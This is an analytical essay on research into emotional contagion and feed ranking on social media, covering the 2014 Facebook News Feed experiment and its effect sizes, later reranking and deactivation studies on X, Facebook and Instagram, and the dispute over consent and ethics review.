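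The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). They were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same general pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on how participants interpreted the tweets.

The increase in anger is close to a medium effect, whereas the largest effect in the 2014 experiment was 0.02. The two are not directly comparable, because the experiment measured changes in the words users wrote, while the audit measured the tweets the algorithm showed them. Still, a gap this wide suggests that ranking can change how much anger people see far more than a somewhat different feed changes how they write.

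To test whether the algorithm selects angry tweets because users want them, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had chosen. When the researchers built a hypothetical feed from the tweets people said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, though possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's own politics. People may say they want tweets that are more high-minded than the ones they would enjoy, but the result is evidence that ranking does not simply give users what they ask for.

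*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media (2025)* measured activity rather than anger. It followed about 10,000 posts over 11 months on r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. Comments and recent activity helped posts climb the feed and stay there longer. Posts at the top also had a higher proportion of undesired comments than posts lower down. Heated arguments may have pushed those posts up, or being at the top may have attracted people who wanted to argue.

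*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement (2026)* simulated a switch from X's ranked feed to a chronological one. Users made 1.5 fewer retweets each on average, though engagement rose in about a third of the months. The paper also describes a seven-week experiment that randomly assigned active X users to one feed or the other. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement, but moving them the other way had no comparable effect.

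This is partly because the ranked feed changed whom people followed. Users who saw it began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. This also complicates Milli and colleagues' comparison, because a chronological feed shows posts from accounts that users may have discovered through the ranked feed. If those accounts are angrier than the ones users would have found themselves, the audit underestimates how much anger the ranked feed adds.

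## How large the 2014 effect is and whether scale makes it matter

Kramer and colleagues report Cohen's d values of 0.02, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.008 for the four results of the 2014 experiment. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. Critics and defenders of the study mostly accept that the effects were tiny, but they disagree about whether that matters on a site with more than a billion users.

### From standard deviations to words

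People wrote an average of 197 words that week, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words means about one fewer positive word for every five people.

| Posts cut | Words measured | Change (points) | Change over the week | Published d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | One fewer per 5 people | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | One more per 13 people | 0.001 | 0.010 |
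| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | One fewer per 7 people | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | One more per 8 people | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The conversions into words are approximate because the analysis did not account for how much each person wrote. By this estimate, the roughly 155,000 people whose feeds showed fewer positive posts wrote about 30,000 fewer positive words, out of 30 million words in total.

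Kramer's summary that people wrote one fewer emotional word per thousand overstates the net change. When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, they used fewer positive words but more negative ones, so their total of emotional words fell by only 0.6 per thousand. When it showed them fewer negative posts, the total fell by 0.1 per thousand. An average participant would take about five weeks to write a thousand words.

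Yarkoni compares a d of 0.02 to a treatment that makes American men about a twentieth of an inch taller on average. If word scores followed a bell curve, a random control user would score higher for positive words than a random user from the experimental group 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The same result sounds bigger as a proportion. Negative words made up about 1.7% of what the average person wrote, so a fall of 0.07 percentage points is a fall of about 4%. Both "4% fewer negative words" and "seven fewer negative words per 10,000 words written" are accurate, but they give very different impressions of the size of the effect.

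### An apparent slip in the published figures

The published d of 0.001 looks ten times too small. Both t and d divide the same change, t by its standard error and d by the standard deviation (SD). For two groups of equal size with N people in total, the standard error is about 2 × SD ÷ √N, so

d ≈ 2t ÷ √N

In a sample this large, N is practically the same as the degrees of freedom, which Kramer and colleagues report as 310,044 for the experiment that cut positive posts and 310,541 for the one that cut negative posts. Their t values of 5.63, 5.51 and 2.19 then give d values of 0.020, 0.020 and 0.008, which match the published ones. But the t of 2.71, for the rise in negative words, gives a d of 0.0097, not the published 0.001. If d were 0.001, t would be about 0.28 and P about 0.78, far from the published 0.007.

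The standard deviations point to the same error. If a change of 0.04 points were 0.001 standard deviations, one standard deviation would be 40 points. That is impossible for percentages that average 1.7, whose standard deviation can be at most about 13 points, reached when everyone scores either 0 or 100.

The formula ignores the regression's weighting, which might shift the answers by about 10%, but not tenfold. This would be the second misprint among the four results, after the P value for the rise in positive words.

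No one seems to have commented on the slip. A July 2014 correction in PNAS dealt only with the researchers' affiliations. Community Data Science Collective's *pset4 worked solution* (2020), an answer sheet for a university statistics course, lists all four values and calls them "miniscule" without questioning the 0.001. An effect of 0.01 is still minuscule, but Kramer and colleagues used the 0.001 in their argument about scale.

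Rounding may also make the largest effect look smaller than it was. The printed fall of 0.1 points could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. Dividing each change by its t value gives its standard error, which should be about the same for positive words in both experiments because the groups were the same size, but the printed figures give 0.018 and 0.027. These agree only if the fall was between about 0.14 and 0.15 points, or nearly three positive words for every ten people. The d of 0.02 would not change, since it follows from t.

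### When small effects are impressive

Kramer and colleagues argue that their effects matter partly because the change to the feed was minimal and because people's emotional expression is hard to influence, given everything else that happens to them in a week. They take this reasoning from *When small effects are impressive* (Prentice and Miller, 1992), which describes experiments that show a cause is important because even a very slight dose of it has an effect, or because it can change an outcome that is hard to change. The effects in such experiments are often small in statistical terms.

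Zwaan (2013), a psychologist who also warns against dismissing small effects, likes their suggestion that researchers separate this goal from the goal of explaining as much variation as possible. An experiment with the first goal can show that a psychological process exists and is sensitive, but it isn't meant to show that the process has large consequences.

The change to the feed was also probably not minimal, though it was slight compared with the rest of a person's week. If the omission rates were evenly spread, the typical rate behind the weighted results was about 60%, so the software removed 28% of the feed when it targeted positive posts. A filter could not do much more than that. If the effect grows in proportion to the omission rate, removing every positive post would lower positive words by about 0.17 points, or one word for every three people.

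The argument that the outcome is hard to shift is stronger. Work, health and family affect what people write, and most of the variation in word scores has nothing to do with mood. Panger found a correlation of only 0.09 between Facebook users' LIWC scores and their daily feelings. If the altered feeds changed people's words only by changing their feelings, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in words would imply a shift of about 0.22 in feelings (0.02 ÷ 0.09), which is small by convention but eleven times the published effect.

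That is close to the best case for the researchers. It assumes that people's words changed because their feelings did, which sceptics dispute because copying or conformity could change words directly. Panger's correlation is also too uncertain to support a firm figure. Quitting a platform is a much bigger change than missing some posts for a week, yet according to Reason (2025), the largest deactivation experiment, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, found little evidence that social media hurts its users. An effect of 0.22 from removing some posts would therefore be surprising, although quitting removes pleasant and unpleasant posts together and their effects could cancel.

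### What significance adds

With about 310,000 people in each experiment, any d above 0.007 is statistically significant. In a sample of 1,000, which Pew Research Center describes as typical for a national opinion poll, the threshold would be about 0.12.

In July 2014, the sociologist Jenny Davis objected in The Society Pages that Kramer and colleagues defended their tiny effects with raw totals but did not acknowledge that a massive sample makes significant results more likely. She is right if a real difference exists, but otherwise a large sample produces no more false positives than a small one. The P values below 0.001 are therefore good evidence that the altered feeds changed people's words, but they do not show that the change was important.

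Kramer later described the impact as "the minimal amount to statistically detect it", in a post that Meyer quotes. This is roughly true of the cross-valence effects. For the other two effects, which were larger, about 78,000 people would have given an 80% chance of a significant result, and each experiment had four times that many.

In *If you do an experiment with 700,000 participants*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) raises a different concern, that an effect of +0.02 in one place and time "could well be -0.02 somewhere else". The large sample makes the estimate precise for English-language Facebook in one week of January 2012, but it doesn't show that the effect would have the same direction on another platform or on Facebook today. A large effect could shrink by half in a new setting and keep its sign, whereas a slight change in how people use a site could make an effect of 0.02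 disappear or reverse. Gelman gives no evidence that it would reverse.

### Multiplying by the number of users

Kramer and colleagues' main argument is that, at Facebook's scale, even a d of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They don't show their calculation, and the figure is hard to reproduce. They reported the d of 0.001 for a rise of 0.04 percentage points in negative words. If just 100 million people each wrote 197 words a week, that rise would mean nearly eight million more negative words a week, or over a million a day.

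The total is large, but it is small compared with the nearly 20 billion words those people would write in the week. Counting more people raises the total without changing the effect on each person.

The total effect across a population matters for some outcomes, such as voting. To support their argument, Kramer and colleagues cite an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, on which Kramer also worked, that tested whether messages on the site led people to vote. Yarkoni mentions an estimate that a single message may have raised national turnout by as much as 0.6%. An election depends on the total number of votes, and a vote cast after a slight nudge counts as much as any other. The total also matters for mass-media campaigns against smoking, because a small average effect can consist of many people who quit entirely. The same reasoning does not apply to eight million negative words spread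 over 100 million people, because nobody experiences their sum.

Someone could reply that small changes in mood add up morally even if no one notices them. If a billion people each felt worse by 0.02 standard deviations, the total would be the same as if 20 million people each felt worse by a full standard deviation. Few people would consider the two equally bad, but a company choosing between two ranking algorithms that cost the same would still have a reason to pick the one that made people feel slightly better. That reason applies only if the effect is on mood, which the experiment did not measure.

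In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues ask researchers who defend a small effect to name the mechanism that would make it larger in everyday life and to explain why other mechanisms would not cancel it. They examined 48 citations of a recent article defending small effects and found that 31 used it to justify a result's importance, while none of the citing articles considered arguments against that importance. Kramer and colleagues mention the known connection between emotions and physical health, but they do not explain how a difference of a fifth of a word a week would affect anyone's health. It could if the average hides strong effects on a few people, or if the effect builds up over time or spreads through friends.

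### Strong effects on a few people

The 0.1% figure is an average change in the share of words, so it is compatible with any number of people having been affected. In *Facebook emotions can be 'viral' but aren't very contagious*, Van Ryn and Fordyce (2014) instead treat it as a share of users and point out that 0.1% of Facebook's users is more than a million people.

The rise of 0.04 percentage points in negative words could mean that everyone wrote very slightly more negatively, or that 99% of people didn't change at all while the other 1% went from 1.7% negative words to 5.7%. Someone in that 1% who wrote 197 words would go from about three negative words to eleven, which friends might well notice.

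Ferrara and Yang divided Twitter users into those who were highly susceptible to contagion and those who were barely susceptible, which would fit the second picture. However, their method could not rule out homophily.

Better evidence would come from comparing the effect across groups chosen in advance, such as people with a history of depression or those whose posts were already unusually negative. The advance choice matters because anyone who splits 310,000 people in enough ways will find some group that appears to react strongly by chance. Facebook had every user's posts from the week before the experiment, so it could at least have compared users by how negative their earlier posts were.

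Researchers would also need to count people upset enough to post nothing all week, because the analysis left out anyone who did not post. Kramer and colleagues report only that about 155,000 people posted in each group, which is too imprecise to show whether slightly more people posted nothing in one group than in another.

Even this experiment was too small to detect rare, severe harm. In the comments on Yarkoni's post, a reader asked how the altered feed might affect a person contemplating suicide. Yarkoni answered that items in people's feeds very occasionally trigger suicide, but that removing some emotional posts added no risk beyond that of ordinary use. Neither had data. If an outcome affects one person in 100,000 in a given week, a group of 155,000 would contain one or two cases, and researchers could not distinguish a doubling of the risk from chance.

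### Accumulation over time

The experiment lasted a week, but people use Facebook for years. If each week of an altered feed added another 0.02 standard deviations and none of it wore off, the effect would exceed one standard deviation after a year. That is larger than the effect in the instant-messaging experiment, where one student had just watched a distressing film scene, so the effect is very unlikely to build up without limit.

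Suppose instead that a fraction k of the existing effect survives from each week to the next. The total then levels off at

0.02 ÷ (1 − k)

The total settles at 0.04 if half the effect survives each week, and at 0.2 if 90% survives. The total therefore depends on how quickly the effect fades, which cannot be determined from a one-week experiment with only weekly totals.

There are reasons to expect the effect to fade quickly. According to the account of face-to-face contagion, stronger emotions easily override one caught from someone else. Anvari and colleagues describe habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they encounter it, and a tendency for mood to return to a set point after circumstances change. However, the effect could start larger and last longer in people who are already depressed.

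To find out whether the effect accumulates, researchers would have to alter feeds for months and repeatedly measure the gap between the groups. A widening gap would be evidence that it does. They should also keep measuring after restoring the normal feed, because a gap that vanished within a day would leave nothing to accumulate. Facebook could have started by comparing the first day of its experiment with the seventh.

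### Knock-on effects through friends

When people write more negatively, their friends can see those posts in their own feeds. The rain study by Coviello and colleagues implied that each person directly affected alters the expression of one to two others, which would at least double the total number of people affected.

The 2014 results imply much weaker transmission. A typical cut of about 60% in negative posts led people to write about 4% fewer negative words, so a 1% change in what they saw changed what they wrote by about 0.07%. If Facebook altered every feed in this way, each user's friends would also write 4% fewer negative words, which would reduce the user's own by a further 0.3% or so. Later rounds would be negligible, and all the rounds together would add about 7% to the original effect, raising a d of 0.02 to 0.021.

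This calculation assumes that people respond in proportion to the size of a change, and that friends only read each other's posts. But friends also reply, and replies to a gloomy post may comfort the writer, or start an argument that spreads the gloom further than reading alone would.

Facebook could have measured the knock-on effect by comparing posts by friends of the experimental users with posts by friends of the control users, excluding friends who were also in the experiment. The researchers who ran the 61-million-person voting experiment did measure the effect on friends. According to Anvari and colleagues, they found that the messages also changed the voting of participants' close friends, which made the overall effect larger.

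## What people report feeling when their feeds are changed

Critics of the 2014 experiment have good reasons to doubt that its word counts reflected anyone's mood. Later experiments changed what people saw and then asked them how they felt. People can misjudge or misreport their feelings, but copying words from their feeds is a poor explanation for a change in their answers. Few of these experiments set out to study contagion. Most aimed mainly to reduce political hostility or to find out what happens when people leave a platform, and also asked about emotions.

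### Moving hostile posts up and down

The clearest results come from X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The 1,256 who completed the study had agreed to install a browser extension that reordered X's ranked "For You" feed before it appeared on screen. The team, which included Hancock from the 2014 experiment, therefore did not need X's cooperation. Science later published the study as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025).

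The extension picked out political posts. The language model GPT-3.5 then checked each one for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as dislike of opposing partisans, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed the feeds, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw, about 17 posts a day for the average person.

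The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants of the same political leaning. The feeds stayed normal for three days and changed for the next seven. Compared with their controls, the first treatment group saw 91.2% fewer hostile posts and the second saw 23.1% more.

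Facebook had only removed posts in 2014, whereas the X study also tested the effect of adding them.

It measured emotion with surveys that appeared in the feed as yellow posts. Participants used a slider to rate how much they felt one negative emotion (angry or sad) and one positive emotion (excited or calm), from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("extremely"). They answered an average of 12 to 14 surveys over the ten days. The preprint gives the following differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals.

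| Emotion | Hostile posts cut | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sad | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |
| Calm | +2.92 (−0.15 to 5.99) | −2.69 (−6.09 to 0.70) |
| Excited | +1.47 (−1.91 to 4.84) | −0.09 (−3.75 to 3.57) |

All four changes in anger and sadness remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Piccardi and colleagues report no effect on the positive emotions, which is convincing for excitement but less so for calm. Calm moved in the expected direction in both experiments and only just missed significance. Combining the two experiments gives a drop in calm of about 2.8 points from seeing hostile posts (P ≈ 0.015, before adjusting for the number of emotions tested).

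The slider had a label every 25 points, and 25 meant "a little", so a five-point change is a fifth of the distance between no anger and a little. That is not negligible relative to the differences between people. The formula that reproduces the published effect sizes of the 2014 experiment (2t ÷ √N) gives about 0.31 for anger in both X experiments. This is higher than an ordinary Cohen's d would be, because the analysis removed much of the variation between people by adjusting for their earlier answers. If those answers account for half of the variation, d would be about 0.22.

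Either figure is more than ten times the largest effect in the 2014 experiment, but the X figure measures how people felt while they were still scrolling, and the Facebook figure measures what people wrote over a week.

Participants probably did not give these answers to please the researchers. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, and the proportion was about the same in every group. A few said they had seen more politics, but people whose feeds contained extra hostile posts were no more likely to say so.

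### A reaction to a single post

The two effects on anger are almost equal, although the treatments were very different. If anger depended on how many hostile posts people had seen that week, a 91% cut should have had about four times the effect of a 23% increase.

The position of the surveys may explain this. In the experiment that cut hostile posts, the extension chose one at random and reserved the next free place in the feed for the survey. People in the control group therefore answered soon after passing a hostile post, but in the treatment group the extension had moved that post far down. In the other experiment, the survey followed the inserted post, and the control group saw the survey in a similar place without that post. So both experiments compared people who had just passed a hostile post with people who mostly had not. The five-point difference may be roughly the immediate effect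 of one such post, regardless of what else was in the feed that week.

The inserted posts may also have been unusually provocative, because the extension drew them at random from the 100 eligible posts with the most signs of hostility. This could partly make up for the smaller change in numbers.

The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by placing some surveys at random points in the feed, far from any hostile post. If people whose feeds contained few hostile posts reported feeling calmer in those surveys too, the effect would have to be more than a momentary reaction.

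The day after the experiment ended, participants rated how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media over the previous week, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("all the time"). None of the differences in anger, sadness, calm or excitement was significant. Piccardi and colleagues infer that the emotional effects were probably short-lived.

They may well be right, but this survey is weak evidence that they are. When the extension cut hostile posts, reported anger fell by 0.12 points, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.02. A fall of 0.26 would be 6.5% of the scale's range, and the in-feed fall of 5.05 points was about 5% of its scale's range, so the survey could have missed an equally large effect. The estimate from the other experiment, 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.17), is less compatible with an effect that large. The question also relied on memory and asked how often people had been angry, not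 how angry they had been.

Feelings about the other party still differed the next day. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer towards its supporters, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 points colder. Hostile posts seem to change both readers' mood and what they think of their opponents, but only the change in opinion showed up after they stopped scrolling.

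### Why hostility differs from a friend's sadness

The X study shows that posts can change how readers feel, but not that readers took on an emotion the posts expressed. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to detect hostility, not emotion, so a cold, matter-of-fact post about refusing to work with the other party could count as hostile. They did not measure how angry or sad the people posting seemed.

Suppose a Democrat reads a post in which a Republican calls Democrats traitors, and becomes angry at the Republican. That reaction is closer to the angry replies that ragebait attracted on Japanese X than to contagion. If another Democrat had written a post calling Republicans traitors, the reader and the writer would both be angry at Republicans. Contagion could explain the reader's anger in that case, but so could persuasion, since the post may have given the reader a new reason to be angry with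 Republicans.

The experiment that added posts is closer to the second case, because the posts came from the feeds of people who shared the participants' political leaning. The experiment that cut posts removed hostility from both sides. The similar results suggest that readers do not need to disagree with a hostile post to be angered by it, although those feeds also contain posts from the other side.

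Sadness is harder to explain as direct contagion. If readers were catching anger from angry posts, their anger should have risen much more than their sadness. The estimates for sadness were a little smaller than those for anger, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A general reaction to unpleasant political news would produce both emotions, and so would contagion if the posts expressed sadness as well as anger.

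A friend's post about a bereavement involves no opponent and gives readers little reason to be angry. It may make them sad for the friend, or glad that their own family is well. Closeness also strengthens contagion, and readers know the friend, whereas many posts in the "For You" feed are by strangers. These results therefore don't show whether the effect of a friend's sadness would be larger or smaller than five points.

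A better test of contagion would keep the facts of a post the same and vary only the emotion. If half the participants read a calm report of a fare rise and half read a furious one, any difference in their anger would have to come from the writing. Even this test would not separate contagion from social appraisal, in which readers treat the writer's fury as information about how bad the rise is.

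### Five other ways of ranking a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the six-month experiment with five alternative feeds, also used a browser extension, which worked across Facebook, Reddit and X. Two feeds moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved insults, threats and moral outrage down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties and the other with posts meant to interest both sides. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

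These changes had no detectable effect on well-being. The researchers measured it with the World Health Organization's five-item index, which asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The average effect across the five alternatives was −0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.03). The version that moved toxic posts down, which was the closest to the cut in the X study, had an effect of +0.003 (about −0.05 to 0.06).

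These intervals exclude all but very small effects on the index, but the index might miss contagion because all five of its items are positive, and the clear changes in the X study were in anger and sadness. Someone who is angry more often may still wake up rested and find life interesting.

The other reason is that participants spent little time with the altered feeds. The extension worked only on computers, where they used the three platforms for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day. If an altered feed changed a person's mood by five points out of 100 during those minutes and had no effect afterwards, their average mood over 16 waking hours would change by only 0.04 points, which is too little for a questionnaire about the past two weeks to detect.

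*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* also included an in-feed question on whether people agreed, on a five-point scale, that reading the platform that day made them feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". The estimated effect was −0.016, based on 2,297 answers, but the standard error was 0.282, which gives an interval from roughly −0.57 to 0.54. If these figures are in points on the answer scale, the equivalent effect on anger in the study by Piccardi and colleagues would be about 0.2, well inside the interval. The result is compatible with no effect and with one several times larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

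In-feed surveys appeared about once a week and asked one of several questions, mostly about politics, so the researchers had few answers about emotion from any one person. The surveys also were not timed to appear after a particular kind of post. If hostile posts cause only brief anger, a question asked at an arbitrary moment would usually miss it.

People reported worse experiences with the alternative feeds, contrary to the hope that a more constructive feed would be more pleasant. The difference was 0.038 standard deviations (P < 0.01) on an index that combined questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world.

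The feeds with added news and with challenges to stereotypes accounted for most of the difference, at −0.068 and −0.064. The feed that moved toxic posts down was not significantly worse than usual. The researchers suggest that negative news may have upset people, and that posts contradicting their preconceptions may have been unpleasant to read. In both cases, the content would have affected people's emotions without contagion.

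### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Quitting a platform is the most extreme change to a feed. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), academics and Meta employees paid people to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US presidential election. The main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of the other five weeks.

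After the election, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The researchers combined the answers into one index of emotional state, which improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. Happiness changed most (0.064 and 0.044) and anxiety least (0.028 and 0.024).

In plainer terms, the average effect across the three emotions and two platforms is the same as if 3.8% of people had said they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A typical psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness training, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues cite. By that standard, leaving Facebook achieved 22% as much and leaving Instagram 15%. (The paper prints the two percentages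 the other way round.)

### The dispute over significance

The Instagram result is significant on its own (P = 0.016) but not after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers had planned 61 primary and secondary outcomes, most of them political, and when many outcomes are tested, some will look significant by chance. The adjusted value is 0.139 for Instagram, above their threshold of 0.05, and 0.002 for Facebook, well below it.

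A reader who consults the study only to learn about emotions can reasonably use the unadjusted result, but someone searching all 61 outcomes for any change should use the adjusted one. Either way, an estimate that misses the significance threshold is not evidence that the effect is zero.

After a post on X called the findings "shocking", *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025), an article in Reason magazine, argued that the study had found little evidence of harm. The article quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who says an effect has to reach 0.21 standard deviations to be distinguishable from statistical noise and 0.41 before people might notice it in daily life. He also objects that the survey questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety.

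Ferguson has good reason to say that few individuals would notice a change of 0.06. His first threshold is harder to defend, because 17,802 people completed the final Facebook survey, enough to clearly distinguish an effect of 0.06 from chance. A fixed threshold makes more sense as protection against small biases, which do not shrink as a sample grows.

Uneven survey completion is unlikely to explain the Facebook result. People in the six-week groups were about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey, but the extra respondents would have had to be more than two standard deviations happier than everyone else to account for it. Expectations are a more serious concern, because participants knew they had left the platform, and anyone who believed social media was bad for them might have reported feeling better for that reason. Those who left also stood to earn $125 more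 than the control group. Participants in the X study, by contrast, mostly could not tell that anything had changed.

### How loosely quitting bounds contagion

Contagion of negative emotion on Facebook could have a larger effect than the 0.060 standard deviations by which quitting improved mood, because quitting removes everything on the platform at once. If negative posts had lowered people's mood by 0.15 standard deviations and everything pleasant about Facebook had raised it by 0.09, leaving would have improved it by 0.06. Without a separate estimate of what the pleasant parts contribute, the negative posts could have any effect of 0.06 or more.

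The negative posts could also have had a smaller effect than 0.06, or none. Leaving Facebook saves time and ends unfavourable comparisons with friends, either of which could improve a person's mood.

Most participants didn't stop using feeds, either. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for about a quarter of the sample. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only about nine minutes. People who left Instagram replaced all of that time with other apps, including X (then Twitter), TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore compared Facebook or Instagram with whatever people used instead. If negative emotion spreads just as easily on those apps, quitting one platform would do little to reduce contagion, even if contagion were strong.

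The participants' friends also stayed on Facebook, so someone who left could still catch a bad mood in person from a friend who had caught it there.

Allcott and colleagues describe an older study in which Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that Facebook worsened students' mental health as it arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a News Feed. This is another reason not to equate Facebook's emotional effects with contagion through posts in a feed.

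Even so, these results count against the claim that reading ordinary posts substantially lowers most users' mood. If it did, and nothing offset the effect, people who stopped for weeks should have felt much better, but they felt only slightly better. The benefit was not significantly larger for heavier users or for people who started in a worse emotional state. If contagion occurs, people who read more should gain more from stopping, although heavy users may also lose more of what they enjoy.

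Among the age and gender groups, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved the most, by 0.111 standard deviations on the index (P = 0.002). The researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. The result fits the common worry that young women compare themselves with what they see on Instagram, but if that explains the effect, happy, attractive posts would be the harmful ones.

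### Asking people during ordinary use

In 2024, Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht published an experience-sampling study of Twitter users, who kept their ordinary feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports that they found a short-term drop in well-being and more hostility towards the other party with Twitter use. It also cites studies of daily news as evidence that negative news can lead to negative emotions. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm and found that it favoured angry tweets, and that users felt angry or sad when viewing the political tweets it recommended.

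These findings agree with the X experiment's results on how people feel in the moment. They are weaker evidence of cause, because people choose when to open an app and what to read. Someone who is bored and irritable may open Twitter for distraction and linger on posts that match the mood. Comparing people with themselves at other times accounts for lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy users, but not for the effect of a passing mood on what they choose to read and when.

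When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own participants, the results differed unpredictably from those of their experiment. A drop in mood after using Twitter could therefore overstate or understate the posts' effect on the reader.

The next table lists the experimental results. The durations are the time during which the feeds of the treatment and control groups differed.

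| Experiment | Treatment | Measure | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile political posts on X | Anger and sadness while browsing, 0 to 100 | 7 days | −5.05 and −3.68 points |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 23% more hostile political posts on X | Anger and sadness while browsing, 0 to 100 | 7 days | +5.13 and +4.38 points |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Either change | How often people recalled feeling angry or sad, 1 to 5 | 7 days, survey the next day | No significant change |
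| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Well-being over the past two weeks | 3 to 4 months by the final survey | −0.003 standard deviations, not significant |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Agreement that the feed made people "angry, sad, or disgusted" | Up to about 5 months | −0.016, not significant and very imprecise |
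| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook | Index of happiness, depression and anxiety | 5 weeks | 0.060 standard deviations better |
| Allcott and colleagues | No Instagram | Index of happiness, depression and anxiety | 5 weeks | 0.041 standard deviations better, not significant after adjustment |

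## The consent dispute and its effect on later experiments

The 689,003 people whose News Feeds Facebook altered in January 2012 had accepted only the site's standard terms. According to *Bit by Bit*, the outcry over the 2014 paper centred on this lack of consent and on the absence of meaningful ethical review outside the company. People in the later experiments on X and in the Facebook and Instagram deactivation study had agreed to take part. The dispute was about ethics rather than findings, but it matters for the evidence because asking for consent affects who takes part in an experiment and how many people it can include.

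### What users had agreed to

Kramer and colleagues reasoned that the experiment complied with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software had classified the posts and no researcher had read them. All users accept that policy before opening an account, and the researchers counted this as "informed consent for this research".

The version of Facebook's policy in force in January 2012 dated from the previous September. It allowed the company to use personal information for purposes such as keeping the site safe, measuring the effectiveness of advertisements and suggesting friends, according to *In re*, a case page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group. The policy did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added all three in May 2012, four months after the experiment. The company responded that users had given permission whether or not the policy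 contained the word "research" (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*).

Both versions of the policy describe what Facebook may do with the information it receives about users. A general clause in the older version let Facebook use that information in connection with the services it provided, which might cover a test meant to improve the News Feed. But the experiment also changed what users saw, and none of the uses on EPIC's list would have warned them that Facebook might hide friends' posts to see how they reacted.

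### The Common Rule and Cornell's decision

The Common Rule is the US government's policy for protecting people who take part in research. It normally requires researchers to obtain informed consent and prior approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks the ethics of studies. It did not apply to Facebook, a private company, but Hancock and Guillory worked at Cornell, which has an IRB.

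Cornell's board decided it had nothing to review. According to the university's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results, not data, so he was not "directly engaged in human research". A spokesman told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that Hancock and Guillory had taken part only in the initial discussions and in analysing the results. The PNAS paper, however, credits all three researchers with designing the experiment and Kramer alone with analysing the data.

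The weak point in Cornell's decision is that, if people who help design an experiment are not considered engaged in it, university researchers can avoid ethics review by having a company deal with the participants.

The decision also caused confusion. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, first told The Atlantic that a local board had approved the experiment. According to Robinson Meyer, she later explained that the researchers' letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset". Keegan (2014), in *A Facebook apologia*, still defended the study on the grounds that academic boards had reviewed it, although no Cornell board had assessed whether Facebook should alter people's feeds.

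A board that did review the experiment could have allowed it to go ahead without consent. Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, quotes the Common Rule's four conditions for a waiver:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the research without it.
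4. Whenever appropriate, participants receive further information afterwards.

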